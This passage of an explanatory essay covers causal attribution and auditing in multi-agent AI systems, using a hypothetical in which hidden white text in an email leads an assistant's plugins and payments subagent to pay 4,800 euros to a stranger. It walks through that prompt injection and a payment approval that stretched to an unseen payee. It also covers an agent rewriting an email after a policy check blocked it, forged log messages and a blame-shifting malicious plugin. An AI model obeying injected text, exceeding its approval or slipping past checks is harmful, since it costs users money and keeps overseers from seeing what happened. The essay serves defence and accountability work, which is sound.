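| List the invoices | Invoice plugin, main agent, Ana | Invoice plugin | 1 of 3 |
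| Hand the list to the payments subagent | Main agent, Ana | Whole chain | 2 of 2 |
| Pay the 60-euro phone bill | Payments subagent, main agent, Ana | Whole chain | 3 of 3 |
| Pay 4,800 euros | Payments subagent, main agent, Ana | Payments subagent | 1 of 3 |

Ana answered a prompt about the phone bill, so the log connects that payment to her. Her saved approval let the later payment through without a prompt, and the log kept only the subagent's name.

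The auditor can recover the whole chain for three of the five actions:

completeness = 3 / 5 = 0.6

depth = (3 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1) / 5 = 10 / 5 = 2.0

A perfect log would have a completeness of 1.0 and a depth of 14 / 5 = 2.8. A log's depth means little without the perfect log's depth for comparison, since an assistant with longer chains can get a higher number from a worse log.

The completeness score gives fetching the mail the same weight as losing 4,800 euros. The payment is one of the two actions with a broken chain, so a score of 0.6 understates the problem for anyone who has to investigate it. Operators would learn more from separate scores for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

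The count stops at the first gap, so it can also leave out useful names. The payments subagent is the first link, and the bank's record doesn't identify it, so the bank recovers zero links for that payment even though the record identifies the firm.

Both measures track only delegation, so even a perfect score wouldn't reveal the stranger. Nian and colleagues recognise that some outcomes arise from several components influencing one another, in which case an auditor has to recover a network of influences instead of a chain. They haven't yet done a complete audit of this kind on a deployed system.

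### Missing and altered entries

An auditor checking whether an agent followed a rule can conclude that it did, that it didn't, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the auditor can never tell, however many events the log holds. If Ana's firm required a person to approve each payment but its log had no approval field, an auditor couldn't tell from ten years of entries whether anyone had followed the rule.

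Logs also often leave out failed attempts. In an example from the paper, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log included only the final email, it would look like an ordinary message, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

Some missing information can be recovered from an agent's writing. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text. In a harsher test that removed all the agents' identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method could help with a report that several subagents wrote together,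 but it can't identify who made a bank transfer or reveal a plugin's background program that wrote nothing.

Someone could also change the log afterwards. The weakest protection that Nian and colleagues describe is a log that only accepts new entries. In a stronger version, each entry also contains a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so that changing one entry breaks the links after it. The strongest version adds digital signatures that outsiders can check. A prototype firewall with hashes and signatures added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a tool call, a delay too small to justify leaving them out. But the firewall recorded only the immediate executor and some information about the session, not the whole delegation chain. Signing an old log doesn't prove it is intact, because someone may have changed it before the signing.

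*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the software running an agent, rather than the model, sign each output and the delegation behind it. These signatures would give an investigation into causes more reliable evidence to start from, but they can't show that an output was harmless. For Ana's payment, they would confirm that the main agent passed on a list containing the stranger's account, but not whether the invoice was genuine.

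### Reviewers that repeat what they read

A log could include a field for the agent's own explanation. The payments subagent would probably write that it was paying an overdue invoice, which describes its task honestly but doesn't mention the stranger. The main agent might offer a theory about what went wrong, which could mislead whoever reviews the log.

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this with a simulated supply chain of six agents, each responsible for one step. A defect entered at one of the first five steps. Each agent filed a report that could include a suspected origin, and a different model read the reports and decided where the defect had come from.

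When GPT-4.1 Mini ran the agents, none of them named the true origin in 59.5% of cases. In those cases, the reviewer found it only 4.1% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among five steps. When given the original documentation from the same cases, the reviewer was right 60.3% of the time. Without it, the reviewer mostly chose among the suspects that the agents had already named.

Arslan then removed the single clause with the suspected origin from each report and left the rest unchanged. This had opposite effects depending on whether the agents had been right:

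| Agents' suggestions | Reviewer's accuracy with the clause | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| True origin missing | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| True origin included | 70.5% | 55.7% |

Removing the clause gains 41.2 points where the agents were wrong and loses 14.7 where they were right, so it helps overall if the agents are wrong in more than about 26% of cases (14.7 / 55.9). An operator could estimate the error rate from past incidents with known causes, though the gain and loss also vary with the reviewer and the kind of work.

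Stronger reviewers had the same weakness. On cases where GPT-4.1 Mini's agents had missed the true origin, removing the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. In a second simulation, with software vendors instead of a supply chain, removing the clause helped even more and had no clear downside.

The reviewer also often failed to catch false alarms. It accused nobody in the 7,996 cases with no defect and no alarm from any agent. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the reviewer named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini's agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5's.

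Both simulations were artificial, and the main result came from a follow-up analysis after the study's original hypothesis, about shared responsibility, had failed. But the effect is large and has held up with several reviewers, so it would be unwise to count one model's check of another's conclusions as independent confirmation.

None of the agents in Ana's case noticed anything wrong, so a reviewer that read only their reports would probably find nothing wrong either. If the main agent later reported that the invoice plugin had supplied a bad account number, the reviewer would probably blame the plugin without looking for the email. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an operator can hide the conclusions from a reviewer. The firm could give the reviewer the emails and tool calls first, and show it the agents' conclusions only after it had reached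 its own.

### The cost to privacy

The most useful log is also the most intrusive, because to record what Ana's assistant read, the firm has to keep information about everyone who wrote to it, most of whom have nothing to do with the missing money. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such logs can conflict with laws that limit how much personal data an organisation may keep, such as the EU's data protection regulation, while other laws may require the organisation to keep logs. They suggest redaction, restricted access and hashes, but haven't established which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

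A hash of each email would let the firm confirm later that a particular message was the one its assistant had read, without storing a second copy. This works only while someone still has the original, because the white text in the stranger's email can't be recovered from its hash.

Delegation chains can also reveal too much to outside services. The bank may have a reason to know that a subagent made a payment, but it doesn't need a list of every agent and plugin the firm uses. The formats from Prasad and colleagues that show a service only part of the chain would help.

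*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes identifying an agent's owner only after something has gone wrong. A service that suffers harm can see what the agent did but not whose agent it was, while the company that supplies the model has logs tied to customer accounts but can't easily find the right session. The paper cites a 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face as an example. It proposes a way for the service to send details of the incident to the model's supplier, which would then find the session. Agents wouldn't have to identify their owners to every website they visit, but the supplier would still have to keep logs for all customers, including those whose agents never harm anyone.

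## Working out which agent or plugin caused a harm

Suppose Ana's firm has a complete, unaltered log that lists the chain of principals, the account number and the 14 emails the assistant read. An investigator then knows what each party did before the 4,800 euros left the account, but still has to work out which of those actions caused the payment.

Blaming whoever acted last is quick, but it would mean blaming the payments subagent for any bad payment, whatever had gone wrong, because that subagent makes all the firm's payments. This method also can't identify a party whose fault was to do nothing, such as an operator who left a check switched off.

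The usual alternative is to ask whether the harm would have happened without a given party. Under this "but for" test, the stranger, both plugins, the main agent and the subagent all count as causes. So does Ana, since nothing would have gone out if she hadn't asked for payments. The list is long but correct. The test does worse when two plugins each add the false invoice to the list of payments. Removing only one of them wouldn't stop the payment, so under the test neither plugin caused it.

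### Actual causality

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the same problem with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing one vote would not change the result, so by the "but for" test no voter caused the victory. The paper builds on Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event, not what tends to cause events of that kind.

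The definition needs a model of the situation, which consists of variables and an equation for each that gives its value from the others. An action caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some contingency, meaning a way of setting other variables, under which changing the action would change the outcome. If the action stays as it was, the outcome must still occur under that contingency, even with any of the steps between them fixed at their actual values.
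3. The description of the cause includes nothing superfluous.

In the 11–0 election, each voter is a cause. If five of the others had voted the other way, the sixth vote would have decided the result. The number of changes needed also gives a measure of how much each cause mattered:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this party. In the 11–0 election, k is 5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. A party that was not a cause has a degree of 0. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility.

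### Four versions of Ana's payment

In the original version, the payment needed every step:

```
payment = email AND mail plugin AND invoice plugin
          AND main agent AND payments subagent
```

Changing any one of these would have stopped the money, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

Now suppose Ana also has a reminders plugin. It reads the same email and reports the same overdue bill, and the main agent merges the two reports and pays once. Either plugin is decisive only if the other reports nothing. That is one change, so each plugin has a degree of 1/2. The stranger's email still has a degree of 1, because both plugins depended on it.

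In the third version, the reminders plugin reports the bill two minutes after the bank has sent the money. The main agent sees that it has already paid and drops the report. The reminders plugin would have caused the payment if the invoice plugin hadn't acted first, but its report had no effect, so its degree is 0. This result follows from the second condition, which holds "payment made because of the reminder" at its actual value of no, so the reminder can't bring about the payment.

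An investigator gets this answer only if the model has separate variables for the two routes to the payment. A simpler model would give each plugin a degree of responsibility of 1/2, as in the second version. Chockler and Halpern find the same sensitivity in an example where two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. The invoice plugin's own degree is also open to argument, because it is 1 if the investigator may imagine that the reminder arrives and no payment follows, and 1/2 if that seems too unrealistic to consider.

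In the fourth version, the firm requires a hook that compares each payee with its supplier list, but whoever maintains the hook has left it switched off. The hook would have refused the stranger's account, so the omission has a degree of 1. If the hook had only enforced a 5,000-euro limit, running it would have changed nothing, and the omission would have a degree of 0. The model includes the omission because somebody had a duty to run the check. Without that restriction, it would need a variable for every action anyone could have taken but didn't.

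| Version | Party | Other changes needed (k) | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step was necessary | Each of the five | 0 | 1 |
| Either plugin was enough | Each plugin | 1 | 1/2 |
| The reminder came too late | Reminders plugin | Not a cause | 0 |
| The supplier check didn't run | Whoever had to run it | 0 | 1 |

### Why the degrees are not shares

The degrees add up to 5 in the first version and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election. The totals can exceed 1 because several parties can all be decisive for the same outcome.

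Turning the degrees into shares of the loss would give odd results. Dividing 4,800 euros equally among the five would make each one's share 960 euros. If the operator then added a sixth agent that only forwarded messages, each share would fall to 800 euros, although the other five had done exactly the same things. (Courts use other rules to divide damages.)

The degree also leaves out what anyone knew. Ana's request for payments and the stranger's email both have a degree of 1, but few people would treat them alike. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers how normal each event was, since people tend to name unusual events as causes. Under this refinement, the email would rank above the request as a cause.

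Chockler and Halpern account for what a party knew with a separate quantity, the degree of blame. It is the party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

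If Ana's firm had estimated a 1% chance of such a payment, and its shared token would have been decisive in that case, its degree of blame for setting up the token would be 0.01. A firm that had never thought about the danger would have a degree of blame of 0, which seems to reward ignorance. Chockler and Halpern therefore also allow the calculation to use what a party should have known. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about side effects that are well documented in the medical literature.

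### Who&When

All these calculations require a correct model of the incident. In practice, an investigator has to build that model from a log, and researchers have tested whether language models can do this.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures. For each one, a model must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Three experts wrote the answers, spending 23 to 31 hours each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of them before they discussed the cases.

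Giving GPT-4o the whole log at once was the most accurate way to name the agent, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Showing it the log one step at a time was the most accurate way to find the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would find the right step about 12% of the time. The step-by-step method named the right agent only about 32% of the time. Accuracy for the step fell close to zero on the longest logs. All three methods did better in aggregate, correctly identifying which agent in one system made decisive errors most often. An operator with many incidents might therefore learn which component fails most often without being able to trust the finding for any one incident.

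Results have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through that map. With the model GLM-5.2, this found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When cases and the right step in 52.7%. The same model scored 62.5% and 17.9% when it read the whole log at once, so most of the gain on steps came from the method. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks out unusual steps before asking a model to judge, and reached 72.3% and 50.0%. GPT-5 without such help scored 44.6% and 16.3%.

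On 300 text cases from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the faulty step in 80.3%. It named the correct agent in 85.4% of the 89 cases where that was scored. The benchmark's errors were inserted deliberately, which makes the correct answers more certain but may also make the errors easier to spot than natural ones.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) offers a harder test, TraceElephant, which contains full execution records. Arslan cites a finding that full records improve attribution by up to 76% over partial ones. Even with full records, the method in *ReCast* (2026), which did best in that paper's comparison, ranked the right step first in only 35.7% of cases on one part of TraceElephant and 27.0% on the other.

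### Problems with the answer key

Some of these scores may not measure an understanding of causes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each benchmark it examined, a simple predictor that never compared steps with each other could match or beat GPT-4.1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step in the log as the main shortcut, so it reports its attribution scores as gains over guessing by position.

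The labels can also be wrong because annotators had to blame an agent, even when the software around the agents was at fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that this software had crashed in 26 of the 58 Who&When logs from a hand-built system. In 25 of those runs, a fallback in the software supplied the final answer. The annotators blamed the orchestrating agent in four of those 25 runs and another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21.

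The same restriction would be a serious problem in Ana's case because it would rule out the stranger and the permission gate, neither of which is an agent. If the plugins counted as agents, choosing the earliest mistake would probably lead to the mail plugin, and the investigation would never reach the firm's token or its missing supplier check. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several experts' views of the same failure instead of settling on a single answer, which seems more honest when the experts disagree.

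The benchmarks also consist mostly of unintentional mistakes on research questions, so high scores on Who&When are little evidence that a method would work when an outsider is trying to get someone else blamed.

### Asking where one detail came from

An investigator may not need to know who caused the whole failure. For Ana's payment, it would help just to find out where the account number came from.

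Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions for *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026). The questions cover which policy an action followed, where one of its arguments came from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. Different questions about the same action can have different answers. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, for example, it may base the decision on the airline's policy but take the booking number from the customer's message.

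The method needs no access to the model that acted, so an operator could use it with a hosted model. Small open models estimate how strongly each part of the agent's history supports the action it took over an alternative that leaves out the detail in question. If three of these models disagree about the source, a lightweight language model chooses among their top candidates. The method found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model tested.

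The benchmark didn't test malicious plugins, but this kind of question suits them because the answer can be a party that made no call. For Ana, the answer to the question about the account number should be the stranger's email. A plain text search for the number would often find the email too, with very little computation, unless someone had encoded the number.

It is harder to trace why the agent deleted some files, because a skill that describes version history as clutter supplies no distinctive value to search for. The method also traces only what is visible in the agent's history, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from finding what caused the action inside the model.

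### Running the incident again

A log records what happened, but saying what caused a harm also involves a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The most direct way to test that claim is to run the agent again with one thing changed.

*CARE* (2026) describes a practice for customer-service agents in which investigators re-run a failed case, where possible, while separately varying the model, the skill or prompt, and the tools. They keep the label "multi-cause or unknown" when they can't isolate the cause. They don't blame a skill just because it changed shortly before the failure.

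Ana's firm could connect its assistant to a test bank and repeat the session without the white text. It could then restore the text and replace the invoice plugin. If the false payment disappeared in both tests, the text and the plugin were both causes. If either of two plugins could have caused the payment alone, removing only one would not stop it, so the firm would also have to run a test with both removed.

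### Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine signed records, degrees of responsibility and re-running in one system. They designed it mainly for groups of robots under the control of AI models, but it applies to software agents too. Its procedure would treat Ana's payment roughly as follows:

1. **Record.** Each party signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. The subagent's payment order cites the main agent's list, which cites the invoice plugin's output, and so on back to the mail plugin.
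2. **Trace.** The firm defines the bad outcome, such as a payment to an unknown account. Audita follows the citations backwards from that payment.
3. **Test for effect.** Audita drops any message whose intended effect never reached the outcome. The late reminder drops out here.
4. **Grade.** It calculates a degree of responsibility for each remaining party.
5. **Run again.** It repeats the incident with each proposed cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin.
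6. **Reach a verdict.** It checks whether each party broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance.

The formula in the fourth step looks different from Chockler and Halpern's because it uses a later version of the definition of cause:

degree = 1 / (size of the cause + number of facts held fixed)

If either plugin alone was enough to cause the payment, the smallest change that prevents it is to remove both. The cause therefore consists of both plugins, no other fact has to be held constant, and each plugin's degree of responsibility is 1/2, as before.

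Audita calls a party involved if its messages were a cause of the harm, and culpable only if it also broke a duty. The mail plugin could be involved without being culpable. If someone forgot to enforce the 5,000-euro limit, Audita would report that they broke a duty but did not cause the loss.

This separation protects against attacks that shift blame to an innocent plugin. A malicious plugin could follow the rule "if the mail plugin has sent a message, cite it and do harm; otherwise behave". The mail plugin's message would then be a cause of the harm, and re-running the incident without it would confirm this. Du and Chen tried two similar attacks in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent party's involvement rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable, because it had broken no duty.

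The protection depends on the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Under Audita, Ana's mail plugin would be culpable for failing to remove hidden text if someone had registered a duty for mail plugins to remove it, and blameless otherwise.

### Audita's results

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of agents that solved school maths problems. The group had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. They measured error as the total difference between the reported degrees of responsibility and the true ones. The second test, CulpaBench, simulates industrial incidents whose structures are based on 42 public records of robot accidents.

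| Method | Error on maths failures | Average error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 | Not reported |
| Shapley values, which average a party's effect over combinations of parties | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |

The true degrees of responsibility come from the same theory that Audita implements, so the comparison favours it. A judge that may name only one culprit can't score perfectly when two are each half responsible. The results show that Audita computes the degrees its theory prescribes, but not that the theory is right. Audita also did worse than Shapley values with the smallest model tested, where its error was 0.111 and theirs was 0.041.

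Two other findings depend less on the formula. In 138 of the 145 bad outcomes on the maths problems, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator had a duty that would have prevented the error if fulfilled. In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, Audita named nobody, while the language-model judges named someone in every run, even though "none" was an option. A firm that asks a language model who was at fault should therefore expect a name even when nobody was responsible.

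When Du and Chen added forged messages to an unsigned copy of the record, the forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 trials. With signed messages, Audita rejected every forgery and its verdict stayed the same. Deleting messages could make the result less certain, so Audita reports a range of possible degrees and identifies who wrote the missing messages.

A reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases on the original Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run. Ordinary judges using the same model scored between 41.3% and 51.1%. Audita's advantage therefore depends on being able to re-run the incident.

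### What Audita assumes

Du and Chen assume that investigators can re-run the whole system exactly, that all influence between parties passes through the recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key.

Hosted models break the first assumption. If Ana's assistant uses a model on another company's servers, the same input may produce different outputs, and the company may have retired the model by the time anyone investigates. Audita then has to re-run the incident many times with and without the suspected cause and compare how often the harm occurs. The measured fall must exceed the required margin by

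2 × √( ln(4/α) / 2n )

where n is the number of runs of each version and α is the accepted chance of a false report. With 100 runs and α at 5%, this comes to about 0.30. Suppose the white text leads to the payment in one run out of five, and the payment never happens without it. The expected fall is only 0.20, so Audita would probably report no cause, although the text did cause the payment that Ana's firm is investigating. Even with a required margin of zero, the firm would need more than 200 runs of each version to have a reasonable chance of confirming it. This errs in favour of the accused, which is a sensible choice for a system that assigns blame, but it makes unreliable injections hard to prove.

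Plugins can easily break the second assumption. A background program may change a file that another agent reads later, and a poisoned tool description can influence the model even if the tool's server never receives a call. In one experiment, Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel. Responsibility amounting to 0.157 became invisible to Audita, but it did not shift that amount onto anyone else in 1,200 trials. Audita can still find involvement from the recorded evidence, but clearing a plugin means only that this evidence contains nothing against it. Recording each skill and tool description as a signed message from its supplier would close part of this gap.

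The third assumption may also fail for some plugins. OpenClaw runs plugins in the same process as its gateway, so a hostile plugin could probably read any signing keys stored there and sign messages in another plugin's name.

Audita treats a citation as the author's admission that it acted because of an earlier message, but a language model's output is not a reliable guide to which input it followed. If the surrounding software cites everything in the model's context, the payment will cite all 14 emails. Re-running can narrow these down, but the time needed grows quickly with the number of possible causes. In Du and Chen's tests, a query with 8 possible causes took 0.92 seconds and one with 14 took 62.1 seconds, not counting the time a hosted model would need.

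### Parties that only passed text on

Audita marks a party as a conduit if it faithfully relayed what it received. A conduit can still have a degree of responsibility of 1, because the harm might not have happened if any party in the chain had been missing, but the label distinguishes it from the party where the problem began.

Deng and colleagues give an example from Who&When. One agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, a second overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the table with another list, and a later step repeated the wrong total. DeFA correctly identified the second step as the decisive error, the only one of the three that changed the content rather than passing it on.

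In Ana's case, the stranger wrote the instruction in an email and the mail plugin passed it on. The invoice plugin turned it into an entry on a list of debts, which the main agent handed over unchanged. If the test is which component altered the content, the invoice plugin is the most important one to examine after the stranger.

The meaning of "faithful" is less clear. The mail plugin reproduced every character of the message, including the white text. A person opening the same email would not have seen that text, so the plugin was faithful to the file but not to what the reader would see. A plugin that summarised the email might drop the hidden line by accident, or repeat it in visible text, making it look like a genuine bill.

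A plugin's maker can also be responsible for a harmful instruction that the plugin only passed on. Sentry only passed on error reports, and it had some reason to say it couldn't check them all. The maker of a plugin advertised as an email screener would have a much weaker excuse, because its users installed it to stop hidden instructions from getting through.

A malicious mail plugin could also invent the email and claim to have relayed it. Its signed message would prove that the plugin had supplied the text, but not that anyone had sent the email. The investigator would have to compare the plugin's output with the messages on the firm's mail server.

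## Dividing blame among user, operator, agent maker and plugin author

Even if an investigation finds that any one of several changes would have kept the 4,800 euros in the bank, someone still has to bear the loss. The stranger deserves most of the blame, but Ana's firm will probably never find the stranger or recover the money. Ana, her employer, the company that makes the agent, and the vendors of the mail and invoice plugins will therefore argue over who bears it.

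### Grounds for holding someone responsible

A party can be responsible for a harm because it broke a duty, controlled the risk, knew about it, or benefited from the activity. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses control, foreseeability and benefit, among other principles, to divide duties among the companies that build and deploy AI. Another ground comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to do so next time.

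| Party | Duty it may have broken | What it controlled | What it knew or should have known | A step it could have taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | To check what the prompts showed her | Her answers to the prompts | Nothing about the white text | Approve payments one at a time |
| Her employer | To take care of its money and credentials | The token, the choice of plugins, the gate's settings | Published warnings about agents with access to payments | Require an approved list of payees |
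| Agent maker | To provide reasonably safe defaults and clear prompts | What a prompt shows and how far an approval extends | That a session approval covers any payee | Limit an approval to the payee on the screen |
| Mail plugin vendor | To do whatever filtering it advertised | How messages reach the model | That attackers hide text in emails | Mark text that a reader couldn't see |
| Invoice plugin vendor | To take care in deciding what counts as an invoice | What goes on the list of debts | That fake invoices are an old fraud | Flag account numbers it hasn't seen before |

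Benefit is the weakest ground for blame, because making money from a product isn't wrong. It is a better reason to ask someone for compensation. The agent maker can spread the cost of occasional losses over all its customers, and the employer saves on bookkeeping. Ana earns the same salary whether or not the assistant does the work. If the invoice plugin is free, its author may have gained nothing.

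Ana's employer has the broadest control. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an organisation that governs every agent in a system has "unilateral reach over the whole". Ana's firm comes close to this, since it could have removed any plugin or cancelled the token, but it couldn't rewrite the vendors' code.

It is harder to say who could have prevented the loss with the least effort. Limiting an approval to one payee may take the agent maker very little programming, but every customer then has to answer more prompts. The firm's list of payees needs constant upkeep. A warning about new account numbers might be the best option for the effort involved, because the invoice vendor would write it once and it would interrupt Ana only for unfamiliar payees.

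None of these parties did anything that looks outrageous on its own. Writing about public officials in 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. He argued for judging each person's own contribution instead of automatically blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

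The problem also weakens the incentive to test beforehand. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that testing how components behave together benefits everyone in an open marketplace, but whoever does the testing bears the cost. Each vendor can sensibly test its own plugin and leave the combination to somebody else. The mail vendor might confirm that its plugin reproduces messages accurately, and the invoice vendor that its plugin finds every debt mentioned in a message, without either noticing what the two plugins together do to white text.

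### Whether the gate's designer should carry most of the blame

The gate's designer set the limits that everyone else in Ana's case worked within. Ana approved a payment to the phone company, and the gate treated her answer as permission to pay anyone. If the product offered no narrower session-long approval, she had to either accept the broad one or answer a dozen prompts. The plugin vendors couldn't change the rule either.

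The designer can also protect every customer with one change. Otherwise, thousands of small firms would each have to write and maintain a hook. Felt and colleagues built their Android defence into the operating system for a similar reason. If the designer had to pay for losses like Ana's, it would have a strong reason to make the change.

But the designer doesn't know who Ana's suppliers are, so although it can supply a check on payees, only the firm can fill in the list. Stricter defaults also make an agent less useful, as the drop in completed banking tasks under Fides showed, and a designer who ignored that would be protecting itself legally more than serving its customers.

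*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a more theoretical objection to blaming the gate. It divides an agent into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. On this view, the gate is not at fault for missing text hidden in an email. The argument has less force when the attack ends in a tool call, because a gate can refuse an unknown account number without detecting the hidden text.

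The strongest practical objection concerns incentives. If the agent maker were responsible for every action the user hadn't approved, it could have the agent ask for approval each time. Ana would then see hundreds of prompts and read them less carefully, and her name would be on all the approvals. Plugin vendors and employers would also have less reason to take care if the agent maker always paid.

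It would be fairer to hold the designer responsible for what it alone decides: the defaults, what the prompt shows and how far an approval extends. In Ana's case, that gives the designer a large share of the blame. The share would be much smaller if the product had included a check on payees and her employer had switched it off.

### What an approval shifts

Approval moves blame to the person who gives it only to the extent that they knew what they were approving and had a realistic chance to refuse. When Ana approved the 60 euro phone bill, she saw the payee and the amount and could have said no. No prompt mentioned the 4,800 euro payment, so she didn't know she was approving it and had no chance to refuse.

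Suppose that the gate had asked her about the second payment as well:

- If the prompt showed only the payments subagent's name, the amount and an account number, Ana would bear some blame for clicking yes, as a bookkeeper is expected to notice an unfamiliar payee, though less so among a dozen similar prompts.
- If the prompt added that the account number came from an email by an unknown sender and matched no previous payment, she would bear much more. She would have had the information that mattered, at the moment she could use it.

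People who read every permission prompt can still have a high approval rate, because most requests are legitimate. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve about 93% of prompts, but such rates don't prove, as is often assumed, that people don't read them. If one of Ana's twelve prompts were false and she caught it, she would still have approved 11 of 12, or about 92%. It would be more useful to measure how often people approve requests they should refuse, but a product's ordinary logs don't identify those requests.

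In a 2012 study of Android users by Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Those screens were different from an agent's prompts, which appear during the work and name a specific action. Still, a designer who expects every user to read every prompt is ignoring a long record of users who don't. Prudentia was tested on the assumption that people would reject any harmful call, so the tests can't show how much protection its prompts would give in an office.

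Ana could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system that they had little control over. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the early blame, even though a light on the control panel had led them to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

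The payment prompt could have a similar effect. Everything on it would be accurate, but it would leave out the fact Ana needed. Her click would then be the clearest entry in the log, and the easiest for her employer and the agent maker to point to.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse everyone who clicks yes. Someone who turns off all the prompts after reading a clear warning has control and decides to take a risk, and so does a finance director who shares a personal bank login with an assistant.

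### What makers say is not their fault

OpenClaw's documentation sets out where its makers think their responsibility ends. They close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. They also close reports that treat default access between agents' sessions as a flaw, or that assume hostile users sharing one gateway. The documentation describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

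Under these rules, Ana's payment would not count as a vulnerability. The stranger's text influenced the model, but no software boundary failed, because her approval covered the payment tool.

That is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it doesn't show that the design was adequate. OpenClaw's own guidance tells operators to assume that others can manipulate the model and to limit the damage this can do. By that standard, the makers' choice of defaults matters too. OpenClaw's *Security* says the product has "conservative defaults", which is a fair description of its network settings and its treatment of unknown senders, but less so of allowing commands on the host computer without a prompt.

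When agent makers accept that a boundary has failed, they have treated the fault as their own, even though an outsider would have supplied the harmful content. OpenClaw fixed a flaw that let a plugin's files be written outside their intended folder, and Cursor's makers fixed one that let text from MCP servers trigger commands.

Sentry took the other view of the fake error reports and did not fix the root cause. The difference seems to have depended more on whether the company could describe a specific fix than on who wrote the text. This test is practical, but it favours companies whose products are vulnerable by design, since they can say there is nothing to fix.

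Licences and contracts go further than security policies because they can exclude liability. The MIT licence, which many open-source projects use, supplies software "as is" and excludes liability for the software's authors. Whether such a clause is enforceable depends on who suffered the loss and which law applies.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products explicitly covers software. It applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. A 1985 directive continues to govern older products, including Ana's assistant, which made the payment in November.

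Liability under the new directive is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the definition of a product puts AI system providers in the same position as manufacturers of physical goods.

The directive wouldn't help Ana's firm even if the assistant were new. Only natural persons can claim, and a lost payment isn't among the kinds of damage covered, which are death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes.

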